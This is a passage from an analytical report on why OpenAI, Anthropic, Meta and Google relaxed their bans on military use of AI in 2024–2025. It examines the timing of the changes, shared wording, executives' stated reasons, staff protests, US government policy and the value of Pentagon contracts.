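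Google now promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to take on work only after assessing whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The 2018 principles applied the same test to technologies likely to cause harm, but ruled out weapons altogether. The test now covers weapons too, and Google makes the judgment itself. It will also consider whether a project needs custom research or only widely available technology.

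Google already had military customers in February 2025, when it dropped the old list of work it had promised to refuse. It had held a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract since December 2022, and in the summer of 2024 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter protesting against the company's work for military organisations, as Axios recalled.

The change gave customers no new rights. Google said that its product policies and terms of use still prohibited some uses, such as illegal ones.

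### How far each change went

The four rule changes differ in who benefits and in how closely the work they allow relates to weapons. The table ranks them from the largest loosening to the smallest, judged mainly by what each company still prohibited afterwards.

| Change | Who gained | What became possible | Published limit on weapons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Google itself | Any application that passes its own assessment | None by name |
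| Meta, November 2024 | US agencies and contractors, then allies | Military and intelligence work, including planning operations | None for exempted users |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | All customers | Military work that avoids weapons and injury | No developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Selected government agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis | No designing or using weapons |

Google ranks first because it gave up its only rule against building weapons. It would rank lower by immediate effect, since nobody could do anything on 5 February that they could not do on 3 February. Meta ranks above OpenAI because OpenAI kept a limit that Meta does not seem to have imposed on the users it exempted. Ranking by number of customers would reverse the two, since OpenAI dropped its ban for everyone, including armies that Meta would not have exempted. Anthropic's change is the smallest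 by either measure.

This order does not fit well with the idea that companies were simply matching their rivals. A company that only wants to match a rival can stop at the rival's position, but Meta and Google both went further than OpenAI, since neither published a weapons limit like the one OpenAI had kept. Their customers may have wanted more than OpenAI's policy allowed, which would suggest common pressure. The legitimacy effect may also explain it, because a company that expects little criticism for following may decide to go further than the leader. Anthropic's change does not look like matching either. The company already allowed ordinary military customers, and it added intelligence work when OpenAI had announced nothing similar.

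### The cluster at the end of 2024

Meta's exemption, Anthropic's deal with Palantir and OpenAI's deal with Anduril all became public between 4 November and 4 December 2024. A short calculation gives the odds of that happening by chance. Suppose three dates fall at random in the 366 days of 2024, and let *w* be 30 days as a fraction of the year, about 0.082. Any of the three dates could be the earliest, and the other two then each have a chance *w* of falling in the 30 days that follow, which gives 3*w*². This is slightly too high, because an earliest date in December leaves fewer than 30 days of the year for the others. Correcting for that takes off 2*w*³:

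probability = 3*w*² − 2*w*³ ≈ 0.0202 − 0.0011 ≈ 0.019

Unrelated dates would fall this close together about 2% of the time, which is a reason to doubt coincidence. But the timing doesn't show whether the companies copied each other or reacted to the same memorandum or election, because either would bunch the dates together equally well.

Even the case against coincidence is weaker than the 2% figure makes it seem. The three events stand out because they are close together, and the 30-day window is exactly the time from the first to the last. OpenAI's deletion in January and Anthropic's exceptions in June also happened in 2024 but fall outside the cluster. Five dates contain ten different sets of three. Adding up the chance that each set falls within 30 days gives about 19%, and allowing for overlap between the sets lowers that to 15%, so five unrelated dates would produce a cluster like this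 in about one year in seven.

Two of the three events are also deals that changed no published rule. The rule changes are more spread out. Anthropic's new policy took effect 148 days after OpenAI's deletion, Meta's exemption followed 151 days after that, and Google's new principles came another 92 days later. The cluster mostly reflects when companies announced defence business and is weak evidence of when they decided to permit it.

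### Whether one announcement could have caused the next

Anthropic almost certainly did not strike its deal with Palantir because of what Meta had said three days earlier. Three companies had to agree terms, and Claude had to run on a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for information classified up to secret. Accreditation at that level ordinarily takes months. Anthropic may have avoided much of the wait by using a system Palantir had already had accredited, an advantage that Axios noted for companies experienced in government contracting. But even without new accreditation, a contract would hardly go from idea to announcement in three days.

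Meta's work had also begun earlier. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own AI system when Clegg wrote his post. One company could at most have timed its announcement with the other's in mind.

Meta had its own reason to announce its military partnerships that week. On 1 November Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, the report led to calls for tighter limits on openly released models. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing such models. Announcing that Llama was serving American forces gave Meta a useful reply. The partnerships must have been under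 way before the Reuters story, but the story may well explain why Meta announced them the following Monday.

The Anduril deal came 27 days after Palantir's. In that time OpenAI could have sped up an existing negotiation, but it probably couldn't have started and finished a new one. OpenAI had also spent months on its partnership framework before either November announcement. If a rival influenced its decision to seek defence partners, the influence more likely came from something Anthropic did in June or something OpenAI heard in private.

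The companies could learn about each other's willingness privately, through contractors they had in common. Palantir, Amazon Web Services and Anduril all appear on Clegg's list of 4 November. Within a month, Palantir and Amazon were partners in Anthropic's deal, and Anduril was a partner in OpenAI's. A contractor negotiating with several developers can tell each one, or hint, that the others are willing. It also puts the same pressure on all of them, because it wants good models from whoever will sell them.

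The other companies may still have reacted to OpenAI more slowly. OpenAI's deletion came five months before Anthropic announced its exceptions, almost ten months before Meta's change and nearly thirteen months before Google's. There is one sign of early government interest in Meta's models. In March 2024, Meta (2024) told the US Commerce Department that it had heard from departments and agencies across the government that were building tools on Llama 2. Some of that work probably began before OpenAI changed its policy, or very soon after. But Meta described the work as improving efficiency and public services, so the comments do not show that the Pentagon was asking for an exemption at the time.

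### Shared phrases

OpenAI's post of 24 October 2024 and Google's of 4 February 2025 are the closest in wording. OpenAI wrote that democracies should stay ahead in developing AI, guided by "values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, guided by "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights".

The next sentence in each text is also similar. OpenAI said that countries sharing these values should understand how AI can "help protect people", deter adversaries and prevent conflict. Google called on companies, governments and organisations sharing these values to create AI that "protects people", promotes growth and supports national security. Two writers might separately pick freedom and human rights as democratic values, but they are less likely to make the same claims in the same order across two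 sentences.

The main alternative to borrowing is that OpenAI and Google drew on a common source. OpenAI wrote its post in response to a White House national security memorandum on AI and published it the day the memorandum was released, so it may have picked up the language of American officials. Much of the vocabulary is older than either post. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, date from 2019 and name freedom, equality and fairness among the values that AI developers should respect. Google's post refers in general terms to frameworks from the G7 and democratic governments, so Google knew this kind of text.

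The OECD principles could explain the list of values, but they do not call on democracies to lead in AI. If officials joined the two ideas in a speech or briefing, that would explain the match as well as borrowing would. If they did not, it is more likely than not that Google's writers had seen OpenAI's post. That would be evidence about how Google drafted its explanation, but the company could have made its decision long before and then looked for a respectable way to put it.

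The companies' original rules show more signs of borrowing than their later, looser versions do. When Meta published its Llama 2 restrictions in July 2023, OpenAI's policy already listed weapons development and "military and warfare" under a high risk of physical harm. Meta's version groups military uses, warfare and weapon development under "a risk of death or bodily harm". Either Meta's lawyers worked from OpenAI's list or both companies drew on the same standard legal language.

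The companies made different kinds of changes in 2024 and 2025, with no comparable echo between them. OpenAI deleted two nouns, Anthropic added a clause about contracts, Meta granted permissions outside its licence, and Google rewrote a statement of principles. Meta's method resembles Anthropic's in that both kept a general rule and exempted government users from it. But Meta publishes one licence for the whole world and had few other ways to allow one country's military to use its models, so it didn't need Anthropic's example.

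Meta took some of its language from a government document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. Clegg said that countries should use AI in line with the declaration's principles, and Kaplan repeated the sentence almost word for word ten months later. We would expect official wording like this if the companies were responding to a common pressure, but a company hoping to sell to the Pentagon would have good reason to use it regardless of why it entered the market.

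## The reasons companies and their staff gave

Executives at OpenAI, Meta and Google explained their changes to the public, and some also had to answer their own employees. They talked about democracies, China and useful government projects, but rarely mentioned other American AI companies.

### OpenAI and the Pentagon's research agency

OpenAI gave two explanations within about a week. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company rewrote the policy to make it easier to read. Ordinary people were now using OpenAI's tools and building their own chatbots with them, so the company wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember and apply. That might explain why the policy became shorter, but not why OpenAI removed the words about the military and kept the ones about weapons.

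In his next email, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, and had changed the policy partly so it could discuss them. The company gave The Washington Times (2025) almost the same sentence that month, so this was evidently a prepared answer.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, explained OpenAI's rule change at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), OpenAI was helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and had begun talking to the government about preventing suicide among veterans. In remarks carried by NBC San Diego, Makanju said the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out such work.

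None of these quoted remarks mentions a competitor. They do refer to DARPA's challenge, a government project announced in 2023, before the policy change. If shared pressure moved OpenAI first, we would expect to find a trigger like this. But the project explains only part of what OpenAI did, because the company could have permitted cybersecurity work with a one-line exception and instead dropped the ban for all militaries.

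Over the following months OpenAI's argument became much broader. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). In its October post on national security, OpenAI described support for American and allied efforts as essential to its mission. It also cited the White House's new framework, which it said "opens up the potential" for more such work.

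OpenAI was already seeking military customers before the White House acted. A week before that post, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was quietly pitching its products to the military. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, had joined its board in June. That year OpenAI also hired Katrina Mulligan, who had worked with the Army and on President Obama's National Security Council, and who later led its federal partnerships. These appointments are better evidence than the press statements, because they required a commitment and OpenAI made them before it had a large defence deal to justify. They show that OpenAI was looking for government customers, which it might have done even without a rival in the market.

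Fortune also described an August 2024 partnership, centred on OpenAI's GPT-4, in which Microsoft and Palantir offered AI services to defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems. Anthropic signed its own deal with Palantir three months later. Competition is a plausible motive, since a rival's model was already reaching the same customers through Palantir. Palantir may equally have gone looking for a second supplier.

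### Meta's fight over open models

In his post of 4 November 2024, Clegg argued that the world would eventually settle on one open standard for AI, much as it had with Linux and Android, and that this would happen "whether the United States engages or not". He thought it was better for everyone if the standard was American and not Chinese. The competitors he wrote about were in China, and he did not mention OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

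Clegg had made much the same case eight months earlier to defend Meta's right to release Llama. In March 2024 the US Commerce Department was gathering comments on AI models that anyone can download. Meta warned it that limits on sharing them could let foreign technology "become the global norm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). By November, Meta was also citing Llama's military customers to defend its release.

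Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read the announcement this way at the time. He counted 13 uses of "open source" in Clegg's post and suspected that its main purpose was to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation had both just published definitions that excluded Llama, because Meta kept its training data secret and restricted what people could do with the model, including by banning military use.

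On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a June paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The researchers had adapted a version of Llama 2 with 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, a model meant to gather and process intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

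The system probably wasn't a formidable weapon. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the quantity of data "a drop in the ocean", and Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was awkward for Meta because the same policy forbade military use by the Pentagon. Three days after Montgomery's statement, Meta announced an exemption for the United States.

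Meyer doubted that Meta had assembled its partners in response to the story, but he thought the kind of hostility the story stirred up in Congress had partly motivated the company. Meta continued its argument in *Our Open Source Approach* (February 2025), calling open release "not optional" if America is to lead in technology and national security.

Meta's motive doesn't fit either of the two main explanations very well. The threat from Congress was an outside pressure, but OpenAI and Anthropic hardly shared it. They did not let people download ChatGPT or Claude, so they had much less to lose from a law against such downloads. The threat would also have given Meta a reason to seek the Pentagon's favor even if OpenAI had kept its ban.

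### Google's appeal to a changed world

Google was the least forthcoming of the three. When AFP asked why it had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the pledge, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape".

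That could mean competition between companies, but the sentences about democracies suggest they meant countries. Outsiders inferred a commercial motive. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called Google's wish to stay competitive understandable but criticised the company for dropping a prudent commitment without acknowledging the risks. Their inference is reasonable, but it is only a guess about Google's thinking.

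A few days later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Hassabis said that the technology had changed but Google's values had not (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He said large language models were no longer in the hands of a few companies such as Google and OpenAI. There were now "tons of models", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and much of this was "commoditized".

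Hassabis's remark is the closest that any of these executives came in public to citing other suppliers. If armed forces can get a good model elsewhere, Google achieves little by refusing to sell them one. The argument is stronger if other American developers are willing to sell, and by February 2025 three of them were. But he was talking about how many models existed and did not mention anyone's rules on military use. Chinese models and downloadable ones would have been available even if OpenAI had not changed its policy in January 2024.

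His other reason was that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". It is hard to see how a company can be uniquely suited to supply a commodity, but he may have meant specialised research, since his examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. These examples don't explain why Google deleted the weapons clause from its principles. The 2018 version expressly allowed cybersecurity work with the military, and a defence against a biological attack is not a weapon. Hassabis also said that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though "some countries are building them".

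When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Demis Hassabis obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the interviewer asked whether he had given that up to get the computing power he needed for his life's goal, an AI with general human abilities. Hassabis denied it, according to a profile in TIME, and described the policy change as a response to geopolitical reality.

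These reasons don't explain why Google changed its principles in February 2025, because downloadable models and tension with China were both familiar well before then. The administration, however, was new. AFP pointed out that the change came only weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and that Trump had quickly cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety. Google already held a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so it had a customer to keep happy. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the timing better than anything Hassabis said.

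In a letter to Pichai published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) on 19 February, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch complained that Google's post had not addressed the deleted commitments. They asked seven questions and requested written answers by 7 March. The first was about Google's rationale. Others were about whether it was already developing weapons or abusive surveillance products, and whether it would consult its workers before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles. The senators did not ask whether competitors' decisions had played any part, so Google could have answered every question without mentioning its competitors.

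### What managers told worried staff

If there was a legitimacy effect, managers facing a protest might have told their staff that competitors were already doing the same thing. Reports of two such confrontations from 2024 give some idea of what managers said.

Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that objected to Google's contracts with military organisations. The letter, which TIME obtained, linked to reports about Google's cloud contract with Israel. Its signatories argued that any involvement with weapon manufacturers damaged DeepMind's standing as a leader in ethical AI. They wanted the company to investigate whether armed forces were using its cloud, cut off military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such access in future.

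Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she promised that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and said that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. TIME's account of the notes includes nothing about competitors, although OpenAI had dropped its ban five months before. She may have had no reason to bring them up, since she was saying that DeepMind itself didn't make weapons. Within eight months, Google had withdrawn its own public promise on weapons.

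OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril in December 2024, and its employees disagreed about the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises internal messages that The Washington Post had seen. Employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to shooting down drones and asked what would stop anyone from using it against aircraft with people in them. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about its reputation. Some supported the deal.

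Altman had been asked about piloted aircraft in May, seven months before his employees asked him to make a very similar decision. At an event transcribed in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon asked him to imagine an AI system that could shoot down 100 North Korean planes and kill their pilots. Altman replied that nobody objected to using AI against incoming missiles, but that cases like O'Hanlon's were a grey area in which he had little expertise. "I hope this is never an OpenAI decision," he said.

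OpenAI's executives told employees that the Anduril work was purely defensive, that democratic governments ought to have the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees replied that the United States arms authoritarian allies too. Legitimacy arguments usually claim that others would do the same thing anyway, and the executives made that claim about foreign governments. Meta and Anthropic would have been better precedents, since both had announced defence partnerships the month before, but in The Decoder's account nobody in management mentioned them. One employee feared for OpenAI's reputation and evidently did not think those two announcements had made the work respectable.

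This is some evidence against the legitimacy effect at OpenAI, at least for the Anduril deal. It doesn't rule the effect out, because executives may expect less public criticism after a rival has gone first, but not tell their staff.

Protest at Google may also have weakened for reasons other than rivals' example. After Project Maven, Google made it harder for employees to organise by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Fortune (2026). The 2024 letter circulated only inside DeepMind, so its 200 signatures, compared with 4,000 in 2018, do not show that staff had stopped caring.

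### How much silence about rivals proves

"They did it first" is a poor defence of a decision about weapons, and democracy is a good one. A rough calculation shows how little we learn when a company's public statement leaves its rivals out. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that a rival did or did not influence the decision. Suppose also that an influenced company would keep quiet about it nine times out of ten, and that an uninfluenced one would never mention rivals. Then, after a statement without any rivals in it:

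probability of influence = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The estimate has barely moved from 0.5. Managers answering their own staff are probably more candid. If an influenced company would keep quiet only half the time in that setting, the same calculation lowers the estimate to 0.33. These figures are invented, and 0.33 is probably too low for the two cases above, because journalists summarised the answers and may have left something out.

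Executives did talk about competitors when it suited them. At the Brookings event, Altman said that OpenAI should not release products too late, partly because others might release similar ones with less care. In the same week that he defended Google's new principles, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. By 2026, Altman was citing the prospect of a more compliant rival as a reason for OpenAI to stay in military work, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. This makes the absence of competitors from the 2024 explanations slightly more significant. But in all these remarks the speakers presented their own company as the careful one, and none admitted to having followed a competitor.

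Lawyers may also have discouraged such talk. Altman told Brookings that companies were "very careful not to run afoul of antitrust law" when they worked together, and that they needed lawyers in the room even to discuss protecting elections. He wasn't talking about military policy, but the same caution would make executives wary of discussing how they had responded to a competitor's rules. That caution would also make it harder for two companies to agree to keep their restrictions, even if both wanted to.

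Later accounts from inside the companies do not supply the missing reasons. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about Google's 2026 Pentagon deal. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI attributed its changed approach to AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. None of these explanations, public or leaked, shows a company loosening its limits in 2024 or 2025 because a rival had done so. The best-documented motive is Meta's wish to protect its freedom to release models. The evidence of OpenAI's motive is a specific project with DARPA, and for Google there is little beyond general remarks about the state of the world.

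## What the US government offered and asked for

OpenAI and Google both defended their changes by citing the needs of democratic governments. If the companies changed their rules to meet those needs, we would expect American officials to have been asking for their models beforehand. Officials were asking, but only in general terms. Most of the specific measures came after OpenAI had dropped its ban, and the Pentagon signed its main contracts for language models only after all four companies had loosened their limits.

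| Date | Government and politics | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Pentagon sets up a generative AI task force; DARPA announces its AI Cyber Challenge | |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden orders a national security memorandum on AI | |
| 10 January 2024 | | OpenAI deletes its military ban |
| 6 June 2024 | | Anthropic's policy allowing exceptions takes effect |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden issues the memorandum | |
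| 4 November 2024 | | Meta exempts US agencies and contractors |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election | |
| November–December 2024 | | Anthropic and OpenAI announce defence partnerships |
| 11 December 2024 | Pentagon starts its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | |
| 4 February 2025 | | Google drops its pledge on weapons |
| June and July 2025 | Pentagon signs contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | |

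### Early interest from the Pentagon

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study how the armed forces could use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. That October, Biden signed an executive order that called for a national security memorandum on AI, among many other things. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use 72 days after he signed the order.

OpenAI therefore loosened its limits before the memorandum but after the government had shown clear interest. This timing fits the explanation that the companies faced a common pressure, since any company following US policy in late 2023 could see that a large customer was preparing to buy. But the pressure was gentle, because a task force studying the technology didn't force anyone to sell it. Meta and Google could see the same signals and still left their rules unchanged for most of 2024.

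The government offered little money at first. Fortune (2024) calculated that the Pentagon had awarded roughly $670 million in AI contracts in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or about 0.03% of its budget of close to a trillion dollars a year. In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had about $100 million to test generative AI. By then, only Google among the four companies had not yet changed its rules.

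The Pentagon was a difficult customer, so low spending did not necessarily mean low interest. Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, concluded from his survey and interviews that contract law and purchasing rules were among the biggest obstacles for AI firms. The firms wanted negotiable contracts, quick awards, and room to change a product during development. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations they never encountered in commercial work.

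Bowne, a contracts lawyer, also asked about ethics, including whether firms were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology and whether they feared for their image, but his main argument is about procurement. If he is right, the Pentagon could attract developers by making itself easier to deal with, whatever their rivals did. But simpler procurement would not have been enough for OpenAI in 2023, because its own policy still banned military work.

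### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took up many of the same complaints. According to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Biden observed that much of the necessary computing power and expertise was in private hands. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, worried that the United States had the best team but might lose by not fielding it.

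Biden gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group was to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules within 210 days. He wanted faster buying, a process simple enough for companies without experienced contracting teams, and competitions that would draw in many suppliers. He also told both bodies to keep in regular contact with AI companies, defence companies and investors.

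The recommendations were due on 22 May 2025, more than three months after Google became the last of the four to change its rules. The reforms therefore came too late to have caused any of the changes, although the promise of reform might have influenced Meta and Google. The memorandum also came with no budget of its own. CSIS pointed out that officials had identified the same barriers long before and had struggled to remove them.

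Companies could know roughly what was coming before the memorandum was published. The order to write it was public from October 2023, and Maher Bitar, a senior White House official, was discussing its intended audiences in June 2024. Anthropic announced its intelligence exceptions that same month. In July 2025 Anthropic said that its earliest federal deployments had been in national security and had begun more than a year before, which was well before the memorandum.

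Biden also offered the industry help unrelated to defence sales. He told agencies to help bring skilled foreign AI workers to the United States, speed up permits for data centres and their power supply, and protect AI companies from foreign spies. For a company planning large data centres, getting electricity sooner could be worth more than a Pentagon contract. Biden did not make this help conditional on military work, but a company hoping for it had a reason to seem cooperative.

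A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), sets the limits on government use. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they have exercised their constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also may not remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

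For other risky uses, such as using only biometrics to identify people in real time for military action, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and train its operators. If these safeguards would seriously obstruct critical operations, an agency's chief AI officer could waive them for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the outright bans.

The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. An agency could therefore comply with the framework and still want to use a model in ways that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, such as developing a weapon. This difference gave the government a reason to want looser rules from developers. In the memorandum's public text, Biden did not tell agencies to seek them, but the classified annex may contain more.

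The framework could also have made it easier for companies to relax their own limits. Executives could tell worried employees that the government had promised to restrain itself, which would reduce criticism of all four companies even if none of them was following a rival. That promise would have been a poor guarantee, since Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

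In 2024 the government was mainly trying to make itself a more attractive customer. Trump's replacement memorandum was much tougher on suppliers. It directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### The election and China

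Trump's election cannot explain most of the changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their rules months before it, and Meta announced its exemption the day before the vote. Executives might have prepared for a Trump victory, but they could not have known he would win. Only Google changed its rules after the election, 15 days after Trump took office.

Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted frontier models, so government demand changed less than the change of president might suggest. Soon after taking office, Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But Biden's memorandum on national security stayed in place for another sixteen months, and the Pentagon bought from the same group of companies that Biden's officials had been courting. For a company deciding whether to enter the defence market,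 this shared demand probably mattered more than who won the election, since an investment in military sales takes longer than one presidential term to pay off.

Competition with China may be another pressure the developers shared. Biden's memorandum never names China, but CSIS reads most of it as a plan to outcompete China. But the rivalry predates 2024. Bowne cites warnings about Chinese military AI in the Pentagon's 2018 strategy and a national commission's 2021 report. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the technology behind advanced AI chips.

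This rivalry probably wasn't enough on its own to make developers drop their limits, since Meta still banned military use when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. The rivalry must have become more urgent later, possibly because language models improved and officials had more reason to worry about falling behind in a technology that worked. Meta also faced a more immediate problem after the news that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama.

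Google's timing is harder to interpret. Its decision came two weeks after 20 January 2025, the day Trump was inaugurated and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that drew worldwide attention. Because both events fell on the same day, the timing doesn't show which of them influenced Google. It may have been neither, since a company of Google's size could well have spent longer than two weeks rewriting its principles.

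### What the contracts were worth

OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in mid-June 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI joined the programme on 14 July, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Each company was to build prototypes for military and administrative work, and each contract was worth up to $200 million.

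That figure was a ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) shows that the Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998 to each of the three July contracts. OpenAI had received the same amount in June, and HigherGov, a database of government purchasing, still showed about $2 million for its agreement at the end of March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year. HigherGov also lists a separate training contract from October 2025, under which US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI, more than the Pentagon had committed under the far better known $200 million deal. Payments for classified work may not appear in these public figures.

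OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. Anthropic put its own at more than $5 billion that August. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, and press reports put xAI's expected revenue for 2025 at about $500 million. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, so the table counts the $200 million ceiling as $100 million a year.

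| Company | Approximate yearly revenue | $100 million a year as a share of revenue | Initial $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 1% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion | 2% | 0.04% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| xAI | $0.5 billion | 20% | 0.4% |

OpenAI was taking in about $2 million every two hours. Even the full contract ceiling would have been a modest reward for a decision that upset staff and drew public criticism. The money would have mattered most to xAI, which was not among the four companies that loosened their rules. Meta did loosen its rules, but it received none of these contracts, and most users can download Llama for free.

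The contracts themselves also can't have caused the changes, because the Pentagon signed them months after Google's change and well over a year after OpenAI's. If the companies changed their policies for money, it was money they expected to earn later. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* describes AI as a small but fast-growing part of military spending. A company might accept a small prototype contract, and the criticism that comes with it, so that it can compete when the Pentagon starts buying on a larger scale.

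On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified systems. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost none of the terms, so it is hard to say how much the companies gained.

Google already had a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. If military customers wanted AI models along with their cloud services, a rule that prevented Google from supplying some of those customers could have cost it cloud sales too. Protecting those sales is a more plausible commercial motive for Google than the $200 million prototype contract, though nobody at the company has said publicly that it drove the decision.

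Political favour is harder to measure. The companies wanted things from Washington, including electricity and light regulation, and defence work is a visible way to be useful. But personal favour was evidently not essential for a contract. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* noted that xAI got one while its owner, Elon Musk, was feuding publicly with Trump. The Pentagon may have chosen xAI before the quarrel began. The case also offers little evidence about the wider goodwill a company might hope to earn by cooperating.

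### What the companies agreed to do

Access is easier to document than political favour. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The records cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Under all four contracts, the Pentagon could also give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed and what future models might do, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy.

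Working with the Pentagon was worth more to developers than the contract price, because a developer that knows what the Pentagon plans to buy can design products to suit it, and one that advises on strategy may be able to influence those plans. By 2025 the companies were helping to shape the government demand they were responding to, and OpenAI had been pitching its products to the military since at least October 2024.

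Under the contracts, the companies were also to help judge risk, by forecasting the dangers of their own future models and running simulated crises with officials. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thought companies' forecasts tended to stress risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. If she is right, a company could use its access to make the government feel more urgency about AI, which would increase the pressure on every other developer.

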